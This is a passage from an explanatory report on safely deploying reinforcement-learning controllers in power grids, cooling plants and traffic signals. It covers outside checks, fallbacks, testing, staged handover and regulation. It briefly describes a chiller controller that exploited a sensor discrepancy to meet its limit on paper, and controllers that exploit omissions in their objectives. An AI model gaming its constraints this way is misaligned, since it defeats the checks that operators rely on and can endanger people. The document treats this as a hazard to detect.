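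There are other reasons for caution. Malik is the paper's only author, the figures in the table come from 20 or 30 runs each, and the paper gives no margins of error. Two hundred steps is less than 17 hours of simulated time. In the experiments by Zetto and colleagues, a program that did nothing lasted 847 steps on average on a 14-substation grid. The set-ups may differ, but Malik gives no result for such a program, so it's unclear how hard it was to survive 200 steps.

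### Cooling Google's data centres

Real buildings provide better evidence that outside checks can work in daily use. In 2016, DeepMind and Google built a program that recommended cooling settings for Google's data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. Staff found this took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the program control the cooling directly, as Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

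Every five minutes, the program reads thousands of sensors, and its neural networks predict how different actions would affect energy use. It discards actions if it has low confidence in the prediction or if they break a constraint set by the data centre's operators. It sends the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checks it against its own constraints. Because this second check runs on site, it can catch a bad instruction even if the error arose in the cloud program or in transmission.

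If the program breaks a constraint anyway, the cooling system automatically moves to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, and the hand-written rules then take over. The changeover is gradual so that it doesn't jolt the equipment.

Gamble and Gao reported that energy savings grew from 12 percent to about 30 percent over nine months. The earlier advisory program had saved around 40 percent of cooling energy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The figures may not be directly comparable, but Gamble and Gao say they gave up some savings by keeping the program within a narrower range. Their account is a company's description of its own product, and they don't report how often either check stopped an action.

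This program may not count as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out because no public primary source establishes that it does, and includes a later experiment in two other facilities instead.

### Two chiller plants and 83 constraints

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe that experiment in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. With Trane, a provider of building management systems, they controlled the equipment that chills water for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

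The researchers, Trane and the facility managers set 59 constraints on the program's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. The program could always obey the constraints on its actions, such as a maximum temperature setting for a chiller, but it had to predict the effects of its actions to obey those on sensor readings.

It made the predictions with ten neural networks, and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. It generated up to 100,000 possible actions every five minutes, and kept an action only if

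predicted value + standard deviation ≤ limit

Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F, and the networks predict an average of 44.6°F for an action. The program adds the standard deviation of their predictions to that average. If the standard deviation is 0.2°F, the sum is 44.8°F and the program keeps the action. If it is 0.5°F, the sum is 45.1°F and the program discards the action. The program usually picked the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, with an allowance for uncertainty. It tried something less certain 5 percent of the time so that it could learn.

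For three months at each site, the researchers alternated daily between the program and Trane's hand-written rules, and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The program used 9 percent less energy at the university and 13 percent less at the other building. It kept within its limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the hand-written rules did. That is good enough for comfort in a building, but not for a limit that protects lives.

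The facility managers could easily recognise a situation that broke a limit, but they had never had to write all their limits down as mathematics. Some of the constraints conflicted, and at times no action satisfied them all, so the program handed control back to the old rules. At other times, the old rules took a sensible action that the program's constraints forbade. The researchers and Trane had to find the constraints responsible and loosen them.

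The networks also had trouble learning from data recorded under the old rules, which kept many settings the same. Early versions learned to ignore the program's actions entirely. Such a network predicts the same result whatever the program does, so a safety check that relies on it can't tell a safe action from a dangerous one. Its average prediction error could still be low. The researchers found the fault by checking the networks' predictions against facts engineers already knew, such as that running two chillers when one is enough wastes energy.

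Sensors were another weak point. The 45°F limit applied to the sensor on the main supply pipe, and at one stage a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than that one. The program learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the limit. Luo and colleagues list this as an improvement, and it is one if the pipe sensor is right. If that sensor reads 2°F too low, the water is actually at 47°F, and a second check that reads the same sensor will not detect the violation.

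The old rules were a good fallback because they had already been running the buildings. The building management system returned to them if the program broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or couldn't find an action. Staff on either side could also switch the program off. Designers of a new system may have no such proven fallback, and a system that changes faster than a building's temperature leaves less time for the handover.

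### Protection that harms the wider grid

A protective device can do its job correctly and still endanger the system around it. On 10 July 2024, a series of short faults caused data centres drawing about 1,500 MW to disconnect from the grid together in the Dominion zone, which covers much of Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reconstructs the faults.

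A part failed on a 230 kV line at about 7 p.m. The line's automatic controls tried several times to reconnect it, and each attempt caused another fault, bringing the total to six in 82 seconds. The relays cleared each fault correctly in 42 to 66 milliseconds, but each time the voltage nearby briefly fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

Data centres have batteries and generators to protect their computers from such dips. Many also had a rule that moved the whole site to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three within a minute, and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand. At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid and did not return for hours.

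The rule is reasonable for one data centre, since repeated dips may well be the start of a longer power cut. But when many sites have the same rule and are close enough to detect the same dips, they all leave the grid at once. The sudden drop in demand raises the grid's frequency and voltage. In this case, the frequency stayed at a harmless level, but operators had to switch off some equipment to bring the voltage down. NERC warned that the risk would increase as data centres grew.

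A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, a mechanical failure took another 230 kV line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group drawing 1,099 MW to leave the grid as well. Total demand on PJM's grid fell by about 3,800 MW. Operators reduced generation and brought supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes.

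The second wave is more worrying because the first group's protection caused the disturbance that triggered the second group's. Each site protected itself by passing the problem on, like a relay that shifts power to the next line. As far as the published accounts show, none of this equipment was an optimiser or used machine learning to decide when to disconnect. A shield on a learned controller could cause the same problem if a city or utility installed hundreds of copies with identical settings.

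NERC first asked grid companies in September 2025 how they handled data centres. It found that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of the data-centre load it evaluated would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*.

In May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). It asked grid companies to take seven actions, such as obtaining data centres' protection settings and working with their owners to keep the centres connected through ordinary faults. Companies had to report on their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for not taking the actions.

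On 16 July, six days before the larger event, the federal regulator FERC ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year. The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October and would apply to sites of 50 MW or more connected at 100 kV or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). In November, NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

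PJM said in August that the first set of standards would not include minimum requirements for staying connected through dips in voltage or frequency. It expected those requirements in 2027, so the rule that probably matters most for this hazard would come last, three years after the first event.

### When stopping is dangerous

The data centres' switch to backup power was a fallback, as are a junction's flashing lights and a chiller plant's return to hand-written rules. Designers often give a fallback less attention than normal operation because it rarely runs. But it runs in unusual conditions, often when something else has already gone wrong, so it needs its own hazard analysis and constraints.

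A collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows why. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from the company Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and began its usual response of pulling over out of traffic. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

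Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because a stopped car can cause another crash. It was terrible here, and the car lacked the information to tell the two situations apart. The software lacked a rule that after hitting a person, the car must stay still unless it can establish that moving is safe. Cruise later recalled its 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after certain crashes.

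The opposite mistake is to assume that standing still is always safe. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo driverless taxis stopped in the street, some with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car could also send remote staff a request to confirm its choice when its confidence was low. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion.

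A small excess of requests is enough to cause this. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds to answer a car, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On an ordinary day they get 10 requests a minute and keep up easily. If a blackout raises that to 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after 20 minutes 100 cars are standing in the road. A test with one car at one dark junction would not reveal the problem, because somebody would answer immediately.

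The fallback also relied on a mobile network, which the same blackout disrupted. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen taxis could be in the way after an earthquake or during a fire. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, notes that some of the taxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to move them in a particular order. This is difficult if the software treats each car as independent.

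Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It later began an update to give cars more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. A car can then treat a dark signal as part of a known blackout, so it should send staff fewer questions.

### Writing the fallback down

The five-second halt in the flash crash worked partly because a futures market can stop briefly without much harm. Many critical systems have no such harmless state. If the load-shedding program from the hazard analysis fails while some homes are disconnected, keeping its last settings leaves the same families without heating all night, but reconnecting everyone could bring down the grid.

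A safer fallback for that program would be a simple timetable that rotates the outages, with a list of hospitals and gas plants that are exempt. The utility would have to store both on site, because the communication links might fail along with the program. Operators would also need a way to update the timetable by hand when the shortage grows or shrinks.

For any fallback, the specification should state what triggers it and which sensors, staff, power supplies and networks it needs. Designers can then check whether the emergency that triggers the fallback might also make any of these unavailable. They should repeat the check for the case where every copy of the system fails at once. If 30 data centres of 50 MW each switch to backup power together, the grid loses 1,500 MW of demand, so someone who can see the whole grid has to set the limit on how many may switch at once.

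The specification also has to cover the return to normal operation. A program that takes back control as soon as a reading looks good may lose it again a minute later, and each handover disturbs the system. In the chiller experiment, Trane's staff had to switch the program back on by hand after a forced handback, which gave them a chance to find out what went wrong. On a grid, sites that disconnected together must not all reconnect at once, because suddenly adding 1,500 MW of demand could be as disruptive as losing it. NERC recommends that operators agree in advance with large customers on how quickly they may reconnect.

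## Testing, staged handover and approval

A specification can have a sensible objective, firm constraints, an outside check and a fallback, and still leave something out. Engineers need to find any such gap before it harms the public. Much of the testing has to happen in a simulator because, as *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) points out, a learning controller cannot practise on a real power network.

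### Looking for gaps

**Simulation.** A simulator includes only what its builders thought of. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for traffic signal controllers, lists the main ways in which a simulation differs from a real street: the sensors, the execution of commands and the movement of traffic may differ, and the reward may not match the city's goals. If the junction's simulator has no pedestrians, no amount of simulated time will reveal that the controller leaves them waiting at an endless red light. Engineers should therefore first check that everyone and everything in the hazard analysis also appears in the simulator.

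**Searching for the worst case.** Most simulated days are easy for the controller, so random testing can take a long time to find a rare failure. Suppose a failure needs three independent conditions, each present in one hour out of 100. Random testing would produce all three together about once in a million simulated hours. A search program can find the combination sooner by changing a scenario slightly, keeping any change that brings the controller closer to harm, and repeating.

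The search needs a measure of harm separate from the controller's objective, or it will miss harms that the objective leaves out. Searching for the longest wait after somebody presses the button would expose the pedestrians' problem almost at once, which searching for the longest vehicle delay would never do. Engineers can derive a measure like this from each entry in the hazard table.

**Injected faults.** Engineers can also test a system by deliberately introducing faults. For example, they can make a detector loop in the side street wrongly report a waiting car all night, which may cause the controller to keep giving green to an empty road. It is best to introduce each fault where it would really begin, which Boeing failed to do in its simulator tests for the 737 MAX. Injected faults can completely change the test results, as the line failure did in Malik's grid tests.

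**Reviewing the best runs.** Engineers will notice a crash in the simulator, but a controller that exploits an omission in its instructions seems to be doing well. Engineers can sort the runs by how much they improve on the old timings and show the top ones to people who know the junction, such as a signal technician, a bus driver and somebody who crosses there in a wheelchair. They should ask where the saved time came from. A recording of one high-scoring run would have been enough to reveal the car that stopped on the ramp.

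### The power network competitions

The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions used many of these methods. RTE, which operates France's transmission grid, launched them in 2019, and the last annual round took place in 2023. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 round that attracted more than 300 participants.

Each entry was a program, or agent, that ran a simulated grid for a week in five-minute steps. The agent could switch lines and rearrange connections at substations, which cost little, or change the output of generators, which cost more. There were over 70,000 possible switching actions. A line that stayed overloaded too long disconnected automatically, and the run ended as soon as any demand went unmet.

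The round had two tracks. On one, a program called the opponent disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times. On the other, agents had to handle mixes of renewable and conventional generation that were not in their training. The organisers scored every agent on 24 hidden weeks. For each week, an agent got 0 points for lasting as long as one that did nothing, 80 for completing the week, and up to 20 more for cutting costs.

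A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, scoring 59.26 points on the track with an opponent and 51.06 on the other. Nobody earned any of the points for cutting costs.

Of the 24 weeks with the opponent, there were nine that no agent completed, almost all in winter, when demand is high. Marot and colleagues looked at the grid at the moment each run failed. They thought switching alone could have saved four of the nine weeks, and switching combined with changes in generation another three. The last two looked nearly impossible with the tools the agents had.

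In one December week, the opponent cut a high-voltage line at 6 a.m. Baidu's agent was the only one to survive, taking 20 actions over the next four hours, some in combinations of three to five that people find hard to analyse. It then failed after a later attack that, according to Marot and colleagues, a human could most probably have handled. But they also list this week as one of two that were nearly impossible without tools such as load shedding, so the human may have needed a tool the agent lacked. Either way, the agent's success in the morning did not show that it could handle the next emergency.

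Another comparison shows how much a result depends on the test. An agent from the previous competition, which had no opponent, scored 58.21 under the old conditions and 19.10 with the opponent. Baidu's newer agent scored 61.05 with the opponent. Training against the opponent probably helped Baidu's agent, but it may not explain the whole difference, because agents in the newer competition could also adjust power generation (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*).

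Simple programs did surprisingly well. An entry without machine learning took second place on the track with unfamiliar generation, scoring 49.32 points, by simulating 200 chosen actions and taking the best. All top ten entries on both tracks simulated actions before taking them. Van der Sar and colleagues report that programs without machine learning also took second and third place in 2022.

One team scored about 10 points lower on the hidden weeks of the final test than in the feedback phase, when participants could submit repeatedly and see their scores. Marot and colleagues attributed the drop to overfitting, meaning that the team had tuned its agent to the weeks used for feedback.

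In rounds from 2021 onwards, an agent could raise an alarm when it predicted that it would need human help, and it gained points if it did so in good time before a failure. By 2023, the grid had 118 substations and the opponent could cut up to three lines at once.

Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) reports that the score of the consultancy's 2023 competition entry fell from 66.24 to 61.74 when it moved to a more realistic simulator, then recovered to 63.29 after retraining. These are Artelys' own figures for its own entry. Artelys also says it came first, but van der Sar and colleagues name a different winner.

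Each round used different data, as *RL2Grid* (2025) points out, so the higher scores of 2023 don't show progress since 2020. In *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) tested a version of the 2023 winner that could only switch connections. It lasted 718 of 2,017 steps on average, or two and a half days out of seven. They tested it on only five weeks, and the original had more tools, but few operators would accept such a result.

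### How many hours without a failure are enough

Suppose a controller has the same small probability p of failing in each hour, and the hours are independent. The chance of no failure in n hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5 percent. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

To show that a controller causes fewer than one blackout in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours without one, which is 34 years for a single grid. A six-week trial lasts about 1,000 hours, so even if no blackout occurs, engineers can rule out only rates above 3 per 1,000 hours, or about one every two weeks.

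One failure during the test raises the requirement to roughly 474,000 hours. If the engineers then change the controller to fix the fault, they have to start counting again, because the earlier hours were run on a different controller.

Running 1,000 simulations at once would take only 300 hours, but the failure rate in the simulator could differ from the real one because of what the simulator leaves out. Three hundred real junctions that run for 1,000 hours in the same mild summer do not provide 300,000 independent hours either, since they share the same weather and none has been through a snowstorm. Scenarios found by searching for the worst case don't count towards the total, because they are much harder than ordinary hours.

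An enforced limit needs far less evidence. A technician can test something as simple as the conflict monitor completely, and the result still holds if the city replaces the controller. A check that is too complicated to test completely can still make the numbers manageable. Suppose engineers want to show two things:

- The controller proposes a dangerous action less than once in 1,000 hours, which takes 3,000 hours without one, or about four months.
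- The check misses fewer than 1 in 100 dangerous actions, which takes 300 such actions, all blocked.

Multiplied together, these two bounds would put harm below one case in 100,000 hours. Each bound holds with 95 percent confidence, so the engineers can be at least 90 percent confident that both hold. Multiplying them is valid only if the check works as well on the controller's own dangerous proposals as on the 300 in the test, so engineers should take those 300 from what the controller proposes under stress instead of inventing them.

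### Handing over in stages

The controller can collect some of this evidence on the real street before it controls anything. In a staged handover, it gets more authority only after meeting conditions the city wrote down in advance. The figures in this example are invented.

| Stage | What the controller may do | Condition for moving on | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running alongside | Calculate timings that nobody applies | 3,000 hours without a dangerous proposal | Any dangerous proposal |
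| Narrow bounds | Change green times by up to 5 seconds from the engineers' plan, at one junction, with staff watching | Three months with pedestrian waits no longer than before | Any pedestrian waits over 90 seconds |
| Wider bounds | Change them by up to 20 seconds, at all hours | A full year, including snow and a major public event | The same, or the outside check steps in twice in a week |
| More junctions | The same, with one neighbouring junction added at a time | Three months after each addition | The same, or queues spread from one junction to the next |

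Running the controller alongside the old timings is safe, but it doesn't show how the controller would handle a queue caused by its own choices, because the old timings still control the traffic. The next stage therefore gives the controller real control within narrow bounds.

A controller's good record within narrow limits is only weak evidence that it will do well within wider ones. If it has only five seconds to work with, it may not be able to exploit an omission in its instructions enough to hurt anyone. Before each extension, the city should work out what the extra authority would let the controller do and test that in the simulator.

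The criteria for stopping should include measures that are not in the controller's objective, such as pedestrians' waiting times. The city should set these criteria before the stage begins, before anyone has a success to defend. The person on duty should be able to restore the old timings without asking permission or proving that the controller is at fault. After a stop, the controller goes back at least one stage, and its count of hours starts again.

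The city also needs to compare the old and new timings fairly. Switching between them on alternate days, as the researchers did at the chiller plants, will keep it from crediting the controller for light traffic caused by a school holiday.

### When the model or the network changes

A test result applies only to the controller and network tested. If the city installs a more capable model with the same objective, it should restart the staged handover by running the new controller alongside the existing system, because performance on the true objective can drop suddenly as models grow.

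Changes outside the controller matter as much as changes to it. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) calls the difference between training conditions and real ones a main obstacle to using learned signal control on real roads.

De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control*, tested how well neural networks handle the loss of an unfamiliar power line. They trained the networks to copy an expert program on a simulated grid with 14 substations, using the full grid and versions with one of six lines out of service. They then tested the networks on outages of two other lines. An ordinary network's agreement with the expert fell from 76.6 to 34.7 percent, while that of a graph network, whose structure follows the grid's connections, fell from 78.5 to 65.1 percent.

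The effect on the grid itself was smaller than one would expect from these figures, probably because several actions often work equally well. The graph network completed 88 percent of the simulated days with the unfamiliar outages, compared with 93 percent for one trained on those outages, so it failed on 12 percent of days instead of 7.

Models can perform much worse when moved to an entirely different grid. *Topology-Aware Graph Reinforcement Learning for Energy Storage Systems Optimal Dispatch* (2026) reports that the accuracy of policies for operating batteries dropped to around 30 percent when moved from a 34-bus network to a 69-bus one, and concludes that direct transfer was not enough. *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025) also found that models trained on one power system did not work directly on another.

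Some controllers transfer well to new sites. In *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained on roads in the Chinese city of Qinzhou caused only 2.4 percent more delay on a simulated network of 28 junctions in Lianyungang than one trained there. Its learned part adjusts only one number in a conventional rule that controls the lights. *HetGPS* (2026) moved a program for charging electric cars to a larger network, after rebuilding the model of the wiring for the new site. The program broke limits 0.57 percent of the time, compared with 0.51 percent for one trained there.

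Heavier traffic on the same roads can have a similar effect to a new road network. *SelectLight* (2026) tested controllers at twice the traffic demand they had trained on. On the paper's measure of congestion, an ordinary learned controller did 67 percent worse than the same method trained for the heavier demand. A learned controller that chose between plans from a conventional optimiser did only 10 percent worse.

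These results suggest that a controller handles change better when its learned part has a narrow task and current facts about the network come from a separate source. But the researchers could tell which transfers had worked only by testing at the new site, and a city would have to do the same.

### What an approver should ask for

The person who signs off the controller may be a city engineer, a grid manager or a regulator, and probably did not build it. That person should ask for:

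- the hazard table, with a test result for each entry and a note of any that nobody could test
- results on scenarios that the developers never saw, including the worst runs as well as the averages
- a comparison with a simple program that has the same tools, since such programs came close to winning the power network competitions
- tests of the outside check and the fallback with the controller disconnected
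- the conditions for each stage of the handover, and the name of whoever can stop it
- a list of changes that cancel the approval, such as a new model, a new sensor, another junction or demand above the tested range

An approver should be suspicious of a report that lists no failures. A developer who can't say where a system fails and why has probably not searched hard enough. Marot and colleagues could identify the weeks in which the best agents failed and explain why.

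### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act's introductory text describes safety components in infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect people or equipment but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI program that monitors a water main for dangerous pressure easily fits this description. It is less clear whether the description covers a program that sets how long traffic lights stay green, even though that program's mistakes can hurt people.

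The provider of a high-risk system must document it, manage its risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The provider must also test the system before use against measures and probability thresholds set in advance. For infrastructure, the provider can carry out the formal assessment itself. A substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider planned for the change in the original one. Organisations that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it, and must suspend its use if they have reason to think it has become a risk.

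None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list that includes road traffic and electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Systems already in service by then generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use have a separate deadline.

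The Act does not cover programs that only follow rules people wrote, such as the one that sold futures in the flash crash. Other duties apply regardless of the software used. For example, EU rules on running the transmission grid already require operators to maintain N-1 security.

In the United States, NERC's mandatory standards require grid operators to employ certified staff, assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes and control changes to important computer systems. The standards have no rules specific to AI controllers, but an operator that installs a learned controller must still meet all of these requirements. A 2025 Montana law requires anyone who runs critical infrastructure with AI to write a risk management policy, but only after deploying the system.

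The federal manual on traffic control devices separates requirements from guidance. The seven-second minimum for a walk signal, for instance, is guidance, but engineers should still write it into the controller's specification as a constraint.

### What official guidance advises

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany and other partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether the task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and failsafes. They also warn against letting large language models make safety decisions.

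None of this advice is legally binding, but a city or utility can require it in the purchase contract. The contract can require the supplier to allow tests on hidden scenarios, give notice before it updates the model, and keep the old controller ready to take over until the new one has completed every stage.
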